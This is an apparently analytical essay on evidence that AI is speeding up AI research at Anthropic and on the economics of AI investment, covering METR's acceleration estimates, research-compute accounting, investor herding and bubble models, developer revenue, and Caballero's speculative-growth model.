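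Part of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a single jump followed by progress at the old rate could explain the released models alone. That explanation is hard to defend once the internal models are included. Including them also raised the estimate to 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had given earlier.

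The confidence interval covers statistical noise in one method of analysis. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method matters at least as much as the noise. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Based partly on evidence it could not publish, METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

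METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Other factors probably played a larger part when the acceleration began in late 2025. The table applies the 80% estimate to METR's different estimates of the growth rate.

| Growth rate (before October 2025 = 1) | Growth rate without AI's part of the acceleration | Share of the present pace that would disappear |
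|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest analysis) | 1.02 | 7% |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.08 | 23% |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.18 | 38% |
| 2.9 (highest analysis) | 1.38 | 52% |

Even if the 80% is right, AI could account for anywhere from a small share to more than half of the present pace. The table also leaves out any help that AI gave before October 2025.

Outsiders cannot check the 80%. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might hold research back. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers go faster. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. METR acknowledges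 that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

The estimate could be too high if the earlier period was unusually slow, or too low if Anthropic is closer to automating research than METR realised. The benchmarks behind AECI are also becoming too easy for the newest models, and most of their tasks have clear answers, while much of running a research programme is choosing what to try next. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers reported "signs of life".

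Anthropic's view was close to METR's. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described a substantial speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below two, with a higher true figure considered plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. Whether the speed-up reaches two matters because a doubling due to AI is the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

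### What a doubling implies about researchers

If AI doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, calculates the size of that speedup.

Algorithms are only one source of progress. If they supply half of the growth in effective compute, and training compute keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double total growth (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If they supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra also considers this range plausible, but widens it to between two and three because both the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

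By her square-root formula, researchers would then have to be four to nine times as productive (2² to 3²) if research compute stayed the same. Greenblatt's exponents give a slightly lower range of 3.5 to 7.4 times.

Cotra then accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold progress at its new speed. She estimates that after several months of fast progress, the necessary uplift would be about ten, as if each researcher had ten working days for every calendar day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, since large teams spend more time on coordination and cannot divide every task.

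Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her result. The match is weak support for her result, because people have overestimated their own speed-up before. Kwa's figure for the spring is much lower, at 2.5. It covers only coding, and the models have since improved, but a fourfold rise in uplift within about half a year would be remarkable. Under Cotra's assumptions, an uplift of four would double the rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms supply half of all progress, the overall pace would then rise only 1.5-fold.

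The two estimates may differ because METR's estimate of the acceleration is too high, or because AI helps far more with other tasks than Kwa assumed. Researchers may also have had more compute for their experiments. Cotra's calculation assumes research compute stayed on its earlier trend, so if Anthropic bought extra chips for research, a smaller uplift from AI would be enough to explain the acceleration.

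### Who gets the credit for extra research chips?

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that much of the speedup came from faster growth in the compute used for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in experiment compute. A company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas to test has a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments.

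His calculation uses Greenblatt's formula. Suppose AI doubles what researchers can do. With the same amount of compute, research speeds up by 2^0.55, or 1.46-fold. Each additional chip is also worth 1.46 times as much as before, because there are more good ideas to test. If the price of compute does not change, the company should keep buying until its research compute has doubled too. At that point, one more chip is worth only what it was at the start, and research runs at 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2 times the old speed.

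On a logarithmic scale, AI supplies 55% of this gain and compute 45%. Tadepalli applies that split to the 80% that METR attributes to AI:

| Cause | Share of Anthropic's acceleration |
|---|---|
| AI's help to researchers | 0.55 × 80% = 44% |
| Extra research compute | 0.45 × 80% = 36% |
| Other causes | 20% |

Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, lists some of its evidence. One Anthropic researcher told METR that the staff were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Others described trying many more ideas at once, which takes more chips. METR also foresaw no serious shortage of compute for experiments in the coming year, and Tadepalli thinks this is because Anthropic can get more.

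Tadepalli's calculation assumes a steady price for compute, which he accepts is probably unrealistic. Anthropic has to buy extra chips in a tight market or take them from training and customers. If the cost of an extra chip rises, the company buys fewer, and AI's share of the credit grows. By his numbers, however, that cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute for AI's share to reach 80%. Slow reallocation of compute would also raise AI's share, but it would reach 80% only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. He considers this implausible for a company that cares so much about how it uses its chips.

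A labour exponent of 0.9 instead of 0.55 could also restore AI's share, because compute would then get little credit. But AI developers' spending points to an exponent below 0.55, which would reduce AI's share further. Companies that spend sensibly should spend on each input roughly in proportion to its exponent, and Epoch AI's estimates suggest that AI developers spend less on staff than on research compute.

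Anthropic's accounts allow a rough check of whether its research compute could have doubled relative to its earlier trend. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, including $4.1 billion on research and training. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts total compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. If every part of the budget had quadrupled each year, the total would have reached about $30 billion, including about $18 billion for research and training. Anthropic was therefore spending up to $10 billion a year more than the trend.

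If experiments made up half of research and training spending, doubling them would have cost about $9 billion. The extra money could just about have paid for this if hardly any of it went to serving customers, but that is unlikely because Todd reports that Anthropic's revenue has been growing tenfold a year. Higher chip rents will also have used up some of the money. A rise in research compute to about 50% above trend seems more realistic than a doubling. With a twofold uplift, AI would then account for about 54% of the acceleration and research compute for about 26%. These rough figures suggest that Tadepalli is right about the direction but probably exaggerates the size.

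Better data could settle this part of the dispute by showing how much research compute Anthropic used before and after October 2025, what additional chips cost, and how well researchers could have managed without them. METR may have seen some of this information, but the public has not. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate their compute, which would help if the figures separated experiments from final training runs.

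The rest of the dispute is about how to assign credit, which no data can settle. In the example where AI doubles researchers' productivity and the company responds by doubling its research compute, people can agree on the facts and still give different answers about how much AI sped up the research, depending on what they imagine removing.

| What is missing | Speed of research | Share of the gain lost |
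|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.00 | 0% |
| AI help, while the company keeps the extra chips | 1.37 | 63% |
| The extra chips, while AI still helps | 1.46 | 54% |
| AI help, so the company never buys the extra chips | 1.00 | 100% |

AI accounts for the entire speedup if the purchase of chips counts as one of its effects. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have reasoned this way, in which case its 80% and his 44% are consistent. This accounting makes sense for explaining why progress sped up, since the company would not have bought the chips without AI help.

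The relevant case for a shortage of money is the one in which AI still helps but the company lacks the extra chips. It then loses 54% of the gain, even though its AI systems are as good as before. An acceleration caused by AI can therefore still depend on investors. By the same reasoning, limits on research compute look more effective than METR's 80% might suggest.

### What other developers report

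Google DeepMind also uses AI heavily, but in October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This suggests that AI help is not speeding up progress everywhere. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

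A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the company's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). His statement and the earlier one could both be true. AI may be making up for a shortage of easy discoveries, keeping progress at its old rate when it would otherwise have slowed. AI would then be a major cause of the company's gains without having accelerated them. The speed-up may also have begun too recently to show in the October figures, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely.

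Differences in measurement may partly explain the contrast with Anthropic. Each company uses its own index, and METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration varies greatly with the method. But the contrast is a good reason not to apply Anthropic's figure to the whole industry. METR's lower estimate of 1.4, which includes models from all developers, is probably a better guide to the whole frontier, although it too depends on benchmarks with clear answers.

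Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led, so errors in their ratings could affect the estimate.

If Claude took over 26% of the old workload and gave no help with the rest, the same staff could get through 1 / 0.74, or 1.35, times as much work. At that share, Cotra's tenfold uplift would require Claude to make people far faster at the work they still lead. But if Claude's share keeps growing, its effect will rise much more steeply than the share. Under the same assumption, the staff could do twice as much once Claude led half the work, and ten times as much once it led 90%, provided they had enough compute to test the results.

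## Why companies and investors keep spending

Progress still depends on companies' willingness to buy chips, however much AI helps with research. Companies may be willing because they have good reason to expect profits, or because of a mood that could change quickly.

Fear of missing out means both spending because others spend and spending more than one's own information supports. A company with wildly optimistic forecasts is making a different mistake if it would have spent the same amount without rivals.

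Suppose, with invented figures, that a company would spend $60 billion on data centres if it had no rivals. Its rivals' plans give it two good reasons to spend more: the rivals may have seen strong demand, and they could take its customers. After weighing both, its analysts recommend $80 billion. If the board approves $100 billion because it doesn't want to announce less than everyone else, the last $20 billion is due to fear of missing out. Only that $20 billion is excessive, although the company added $40 billion because of its rivals.

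Four motives could explain heavy spending, and they predict different behaviour:

| Motive | What the budget follows | What the company does if rivals cut their budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Current demand | Its own orders and how full its data centres are | Keeps spending, and may win the rivals' customers |
| Expected future profit | Its own forecasts, even if present sales are small | Keeps spending, unless the cuts reveal bad news about demand |
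| Rivalry for a market that few will win | Its position against direct competitors | Can afford to spend less |
| Imitation | What similar companies announce | Cuts too, even if its data centres are full |

Companies and investors spend out of fear of missing out only when they are imitating others. Economists have models of how sensible people can come to imitate each other, and of two other kinds of behaviour that look like imitation from outside.

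### Copying others to protect a reputation

In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein showed why managers might copy each other against their own judgement. In their model, some managers are able and others are not, and nobody, including the managers, knows which are which. An able manager receives a useful signal about whether a project will succeed, while a poor manager receives noise. Able managers tend to receive the same signal because they look at the same facts. Manager A decides first, and manager B sees A's choice before deciding. Later, everyone learns how the project turned out, and employers revise their opinions of both managers.

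For example, suppose half of all managers are able. The able ones all see the same signal, which is right 80% of the time, and a poor manager's signal is no better than a coin toss. If employers assume that both managers followed their own signals, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities that B is able:

| | A was right | A was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| B made the same choice as A | 65% | 46% |
| B made the opposite choice | 13% | 53% |

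B's reputation suffers little if both managers are wrong, because the same bad luck sometimes misleads all the able managers. It suffers much more if only B is wrong. Suppose A invests but B's signal is negative. The signals are equally reliable, so A has a 50% chance of being right. B's expected reputation is 56% if B copies A and 33% if B follows the negative signal. B therefore invests, even if a project with even odds is not worth the money. Later managers face the same incentive, so a long series of investments may depend on A's information alone.

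This model fits hired executives and fund managers, whose careers depend on other people's opinion of them. A fund manager who avoids AI shares during a boom may lose clients long before a crash proves the decision right. The model fits Meta less well, because its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the votes, so the other shareholders can't dismiss him.

### Holding shares that seem too expensive

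An investor who thinks shares are overpriced can still profit by holding them for a while. Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier modelled this in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003). Prices begin to outrun their true value, and professional investors notice one after another, without knowing how many noticed before them. The bubble bursts once enough of them have sold, so no single seller can end it. Each investor wants to sell just before the crash and should hold until

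yearly chance of a crash × loss in a crash = extra yearly return from holding

If the shares rise 20% a year, a safe investment pays 5%, and a crash would take 40% off the price, the investor should hold until the yearly chance of a crash reaches 15 / 40, or 37.5%. Someone who expects a crash within about three years may therefore have good reason to stay invested. Since investors notice the bubble at different times, they don't all sell together unless a public event, such as bad results, prompts them to.

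The model explains why people hold shares but not why companies build data centres, because a company can't sell a half-finished building the day before a crash.

### A race between two companies

Under-investing can also cost a company more than over-investing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI creates a market worth $400 billion in profits, before investment costs, so the expected value is $200 billion. Two companies can each spend $40 billion or $80 billion. They share the market equally if they spend the same amount, but a company that spends more than its rival takes 80%. The table gives expected profits in billions of dollars, with A's first:

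| | B spends 40 | B spends 80 |
|---|---|---|
| A spends 40 | 60, 60 | 0, 80 |
| A spends 80 | 80, 0 | 20, 20 |

Company A earns $20 billion more by spending heavily, whatever company B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore spend $80 billion and earn $20 billion each, although they would have earned $60 billion each if both had held back. The extra spending is wasteful for the two companies together, but it isn't driven by fear of missing out, because neither has spent more than its own information supports. Spending heavily is the better choice for each company as long as the chance of success is above one in three.

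The result depends heavily on how much of the market the bigger spender wins. If it won 55% instead of 80%, the extra $40 billion would bring in only $10 billion, so neither company would spend it.

Evidence is mixed on whether a few companies will win most of the AI market. According to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026), many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, so a lead may not last. However, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that the company told investors it would lose to its rivals without it. AI that improves itself could turn a small lead into a very large one. Companies and investors who believe this have a reason to spend heavily, whether or not they are right.

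### What executives say

Executives often describe their spending as this kind of race. On a call with investors in July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing". He added that Alphabet could find other uses for the infrastructure if it built too much. In a September 2025 podcast interview, Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the higher risk.

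Pichai's point about other uses is a good one, because those uses reduce the cost of over-investing. But neither man attached a probability to success, so outsiders can't check whether the calculations justify the budgets. An executive who was just copying competitors would probably give the same explanation, since few would admit it.

In June 2024, Jim Covello, head of global equity research at Goldman Sachs, thought hype and fear of missing out had left big technology companies no choice but to join the AI race. He expected investors' enthusiasm to fade if important uses did not appear within 12 to 18 months. Customers have since started paying far more for AI.

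### The case that revenue justifies the spending

Anthropic's sales have grown about tenfold or more each year since 2023, and OpenAI's have nearly tripled in the past year. The annual rates in the table are a recent sales pace extended to twelve months.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | OpenAI's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.04bn | |
| 2024 | $0.39bn | |
| 2025 | $4.6bn | $13.1bn |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.4bn | about $3.5bn |
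| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0bn | $10bn |
| Latest annual rate | $81bn (end of October) | about $50bn (end of November) |

Anthropic and OpenAI's combined quarterly revenue rose about 5.5-fold in a year, while capital spending by the four biggest hyperscalers rose 1.8-fold. Anthropic's yearly figures come from IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026), and its quarterly figures come from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports OpenAI's latest quarterly revenue and its growth over the year.

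Growth among existing customers is especially good evidence of real demand, because they have had time to find out whether the product is useful. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Some of that increase may still have come from customers' managers fearing that they would fall behind.

### Removing circular sales

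Circular deals could make these figures look better than they are. Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest shareholders among its business partners and also its largest sources of revenue, according to PitchBook (2026). Whether that revenue is circular depends largely on who finally pays. A bank that buys Claude through Amazon's cloud is a real customer, even though Amazon owns shares in Anthropic. But Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, including the part Amazon keeps, and records that part as a marketing cost.

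If half of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 were circular or belonged to resellers, and none of its revenue a year earlier were, its sales would still have grown sixfold. Applying this deliberately harsh adjustment to both developers leaves combined growth of about 2.8-fold, faster than the growth in hyperscalers' capital spending. Accounting choices matter more for comparisons between companies. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, writes that OpenAI's annual revenue rate fell from about $70 billion to $50 billion, partly because of an accounting change.

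Circular money can also inflate the sales of cloud companies. Suppose a developer has $10 billion of revenue and $25 billion of costs, including $10 billion it pays to a cloud company that owns shares in the developer. Revenue covers 40% of the costs, and investors supply the rest. If the same split applies to every bill, investors fund $6 billion of the cloud company's sales, and some of that money may have come from the cloud company itself.

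### Is there enough revenue?

The five largest hyperscalers' capital spending from 2024 to 2026 will come to about $1.43 trillion. By a rough calculation, for the companies to recover that over five years with a 10% annual return, the assets would have to bring in about $380 billion a year after running costs. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue is running at about $131 billion a year, or 35% of that.

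This target is too high in some respects, because buildings last longer than five years and some of the money went on warehouses. The two developers also use only a minority of the world's AI compute, and the rest earns money in other ways. But developers can't spend all their revenue on compute, since they must also pay their staff. If the developers' revenue nearly tripled again, it would match the full $380 billion. An investor could reasonably have expected that from the past three years, without being influenced by other investors.

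The latest figures make such growth less certain. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year, and Anthropic's annualized revenue rose by another $10 billion in October. OpenAI's annualized revenue was the same at the end of November as two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections, according to *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026).

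Anthropic and OpenAI also differ in profitability. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. It then made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, though it remained profitable before staff share awards and charitable donations. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that OpenAI's adjusted losses grew despite record revenue. Rapid sales growth makes the industry's spending easier to defend, but it does not show that every company's budget is sensible.

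### Orders, shortages and promises

Anthropic's purchases show that some of the demand already exists. In the third quarter, it spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts. A company that only wanted to keep up with its rivals' announcements would have little reason to pay extra for computers it could use immediately. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* said that without enough compute, Anthropic would have to limit customers' use, delay new customers or buy scarcer capacity elsewhere. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors in October 2025 that her company had been short of capacity for many quarters.

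The larger commitments for later years depend on forecasts. By early November 2026, Anthropic had promised to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on compute, and expected to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That is about $106 billion a year, more than its annual revenue of $81 billion at October's rate. Anthropic says it earns more than $2 of revenue for every dollar it spends on compute, although its first-half figures give only about $1.35 if research compute is included. To earn $2 per dollar, it would need average revenue of about $213 billion a year through 2030, or 2.6 times its October rate.

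That forecast is plausible after a year in which sales grew twelvefold, but Anthropic does not have contracts to match it. In June, its customers had agreed to buy only about $10.8 billion of future services. Anthropic itself had promised to spend at least $475 billion on cloud computing alone. Current demand therefore can't explain the long-term commitments, which are mainly a bet on future profit.

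This also affects how much weight to give cloud companies' order backlogs. Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud, which Google can count as future business. The order gives Google a good reason to build, but it isn't separate evidence that businesses want AI, because it is based on Anthropic's forecast of the same demand. Some orders are also less firm than they look. Anthropic's agreement to rent computers from SpaceX runs until May 2029, but either side can cancel it with 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

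### Shareholders have become more doubtful

Investors became less enthusiastic about AI spending in 2026. If their enthusiasm were setting the size of that spending, companies should slow down in response. Bank of America surveyed 169 fund managers with $461 billion of assets between 6 and 12 November, according to Eastmoney's Chinese-language report *美银全球基金经理调查：科技股净超配比例现2006年以来最大降幅* (2026). *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020, and 52% expected at least one AI hyperscaler to announce a cut within six months. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) adds that 38% thought companies were overspending on AI. The share who named an AI bubble as the biggest risk rose from 23% to 34% in a month, according to *Bank of America* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

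Yet many managers kept their shares. The survey's "net overweight" is the percentage of managers who hold more technology shares than their benchmark minus the percentage who hold less. It fell from 37% to 12%, the biggest monthly drop since 2006, but stayed positive. Managers also held only 3.6% of their assets in cash. In October 2025, 54% of respondents to the same survey had already said AI shares were in a bubble.

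One would expect these answers from investors riding a bubble, but pessimists may simply have sold while optimists kept buying. The published percentages do not show whether the managers who feared a bubble still held the shares.

Higher spending has also become less reliable at raising share prices. In October 2025, Meta's shares fell 11% the day after it raised its spending plans, though it had also reported a large tax charge. In January 2026, they rose about 10% when Meta announced a much bigger increase together with strong advertising sales. Microsoft's shares fell about 10% the same day, after it reported record spending and slower cloud growth. Investors were evidently looking for sales to match the spending. Kommersant reports that higher capital spending used to support technology companies' valuations, but that during 2026 investors began to ask more often whether future income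 would justify it. The 12% fall in Alphabet's shares after it reported negative free cash flow is consistent with this.

Despite these doubts, Amazon and Alphabet plan to spend more in 2027. This counts against the idea that executives raise their budgets to please excited shareholders. They may be copying each other, racing each other or responding to strong orders, and the plans don't show which. Investors' views can still matter, because companies without enough cash flow of their own need to raise money.

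### How to recognise fear of missing out

Much of the evidence that people cite on either side fits more than one motive:

| Observation | Does it separate fear of missing out from reasonable expectations? |
|---|---|
| The spending later loses money | No. A good bet can fail. |
| Executives say that falling behind is the bigger risk | No. A careful strategist and an imitator could both say this. |
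| Cloud companies report large backlogs | Barely. Much of the backlog may come from a few developers' forecasts. |
| Developers' revenue grows several-fold a year | Partly. It makes high forecasts reasonable, but doesn't prove that companies used them to set budgets. |
| A company pays extra for compute to serve waiting customers | Yes. It points to current demand. |
| A company cuts its plans when its own sales disappoint | Yes. It suggests that the budget follows the company's own information. |
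| A company raises its budget after a rival does, with no change in its own orders or forecasts | Only if the two do not compete. Otherwise it could be a race. |

Public evidence supports expected profit and rivalry as the main motives, with current demand explaining part of the spending. Fear of missing out may add to the total, especially among investors who know little about the companies' orders, but no public evidence shows how much. Internal documents would be the best evidence of its effect. For example, if a hyperscaler's analysts had recommended a budget that allowed for what rivals would do, and the board had approved a larger one to match a competitor's announcement, the difference would be a direct measure of fear of missing out.

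A large spending cut by one hyperscaler would help test whether the others imitate it. If it cut because it had lost customers to rivals, companies with full data centres would still have good reason to keep building. If they cut their budgets too, with no change in their own orders, imitation would be a more likely explanation, particularly for companies that don't compete with the first. Microsoft's $5 billion reduction in October doesn't provide this test, because late deliveries caused it.

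## How high valuations can sustain an investment boom

High share prices let companies raise money cheaply, and what the companies build may later earn the profits that justify the prices. Investors can therefore push prices up without copying each other or making a mistake. In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, the MIT economist Ricardo Caballero (2026) models such a boom, which he calls speculative growth. The boom in his model is rational, but it continues only while investors expect it to.

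### How the model works

Extra machines normally earn less and less, because the same number of workers has to operate more of them. AI weakens this effect by doing some of the workers' jobs. In the model,

output = A × (conventional capital)^α × (effective labour)^(1−α)

effective labour = 1 + γ × AI capital

The 1 stands for the human workforce, and γ is the amount of labour one unit of AI capital supplies. A is general productivity, and α is the weight of conventional capital, which Caballero sets at 0.33. While companies are deploying AI, effective labour grows in step with conventional capital, so the return on capital stays flat. It starts falling again once AI reaches a limit, such as a shortage of data or compute.

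In a February 2026 revision, Caballero gives illustrative values for all the parameters. With these values, a 3.5-fold increase in capital would cut its yearly return from 6.6% to 2.8% without AI, but only to 4.7% with AI.

AI also shifts income from workers to the owners of capital. Workers in the model spend all their wages, while owners save a larger share as they get richer:

owners' consumption = κ × wealth^φ

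Here κ is a constant and φ is less than 1. With Caballero's values, φ is about 0.18, so doubling the owners' wealth raises their consumption by only 13%. Their extra saving eventually lowers the interest rate, an effect Caballero calls the funding feedback.

A lower interest rate makes assets more valuable. For example, an asset that pays $6 a year forever is worth $100 at 6% interest and $150 at 4%. Economists compare the market value of capital with the cost of replacing it, and call the ratio Tobin's q. When q is high, companies can profit by building more:

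yearly growth of capital = ψ × ln(q) − δ

The share of capital that wears out each year is δ, and ψ sets how strongly investment responds to valuations. With Caballero's values (ψ = 3 and δ = 5%), capital stays constant when q is 1.017, grows by about 24% a year when q is 1.10, and shrinks by 5% a year when q is 1.00.

### Why two outcomes are possible

The economy can settle only where capital earns exactly what investors require:

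return on capital = (interest rate + δ) × q

As capital accumulates, the return falls because of diminishing returns, and the requirement falls because richer owners save more. But while companies are deploying AI, the return stays flat and the requirement keeps falling, so the two can be equal at three different levels of capital. The table shows Caballero's three levels, in arbitrary units, with the other figures calculated from his equations.

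| Outcome | Capital | Return on capital | Interest rate | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.224 | 6.6% | 1.4% | 67% |
| Middle | 0.384 | 5.8% | 0.7% | 58% |
| High | 0.790 | 4.7% | −0.4% | 46% |

Any small disturbance pushes the economy away from the middle level, so only the low and high outcomes can last. The negative interest rate comes from simplifying how owners save. With the exact saving rule in Caballero's appendix, the high outcome has 2.9 times as much capital as the low one and an interest rate of about 0.6%.

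A change in expectations can move the economy from the low outcome to the high one. Once investors become optimistic, q jumps and companies start building. They deploy AI, owners grow richer, and their saving pushes the interest rate down. Eventually q returns to 1.017, but by then there is far more capital, so its total market value is much higher. The economy can't reach the high outcome without a period of high valuations, because capital doesn't grow while q stays at 1.017.

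The boom also depends on adjustment costs, the extra costs of expanding quickly. For AI, these include the construction delays and component shortages described earlier. If companies could expand quickly and cheaply, new capital would keep q close to its normal level, and investors would not get the capital gains that reward them for funding the boom before interest rates fall. If expansion were extremely costly, only implausibly high valuations would produce a boom. Caballero sees no particular reason why AI's adjustment costs should be outside the range that allows a boom, but he does not measure them.

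A loss of confidence reverses the process. If investors start to expect the low outcome, q drops and companies stop replacing capital as it wears out. Owners then have less wealth and save less, so the interest rate rises again and the pessimists turn out to be right. Disappointing news about AI could start this, but so could a financial shock unrelated to the technology. Capital in Caballero's example depreciates by 5% a year, while servers that last six years lose about 17% of their original value each year, so the decline might be faster for AI.

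### Where the idea came from

Caballero first developed this idea to explain the American boom of the 1990s. He and Hammour presented an early version in *Speculative Growth* (2002). Caballero, Farhi and Hammour published the main model in *Speculative Growth: Hints from the U.S. Economy* (2006). They calculated that real interest rates (rates after inflation) on ten-year government bonds averaged about two percentage points lower in the 1990s than in the 1980s. This decline could explain more than half of the rise in share valuations in the second half of the 1990s.

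An investment boom should normally raise interest rates, because companies compete for savings. Caballero and his co-authors therefore looked for ways growth could increase the supply of funding. They suggested government surpluses, money from abroad, easier finance for young companies, and technical progress that made equipment cheaper. In the AI model, the extra funding comes from saving by wealthy owners.

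In the model, a pure bubble, an asset that people buy only to resell, can also grow alongside the investment boom. The bubble takes some funding away from real investment, and if the boom collapses, the bubble bursts too.

The economics writer Matthew Klein disputes this history of interest rates and finds that real rates rose during the 1990s productivity boom. The US government also ran surpluses in the late 1990s, but now it borrows heavily and competes with data centres for savings. The funding feedback from AI would have to outweigh this borrowing.

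### What the model leaves out

Caballero calls his paper a "possibility argument" and does not claim that current valuations are fully rational. He shows that a boom can be both rational and fragile, which makes excess enthusiasm even harder to identify. If two outcomes are possible, the returns an investor should expect depend on what other investors believe, so optimistic and pessimistic forecasts could both be reasonable.

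The model describes how capital accumulates and contains no measure of AI capability. Because γ is fixed, a unit of AI capital never becomes more useful through better chips or algorithms.

Better algorithms would enter the model as a higher γ. In Caballero's equations, raising γ by about a fifth, from 1.85 to 2.2, makes AI worth deploying even at the low level of capital. Above that point, the low outcome disappears and the boom no longer depends on confidence. The exact threshold means little because the parameters are illustrative. But the calculation suggests that AI that improves its own algorithms could make investment in AI less fragile, as well as speeding up research directly.

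### Would investors who expect powerful AI push interest rates up?

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argue that real interest rates would already be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. By this they mean AI that greatly speeds up economic growth or threatens human survival. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to die in a catastrophe. In both cases borrowers must offer higher interest to attract money. A common textbook approximation is

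real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of catastrophe + 2 × expected growth of consumption

The 2 is a conventional assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With impatience of 1%, no risk of catastrophe and growth of 1.5%, the rate is 4%. If people expected 10% growth, the rate would be 21%.

Real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low when the essay appeared, so Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors did not expect transformative AI for decades or markets were badly wrong. Their follow-up paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), presents evidence from many countries that higher growth expectations go with higher long-term real rates.

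In Caballero's model, too, rapid consumption growth can keep interest rates high early in the boom, but rates fall sharply later as wealthy owners save more. Low long-term rates could therefore mean that investors expect large gains from AI, with most going to people who will save them. The disagreement is largely about who receives the gains and how much they save.

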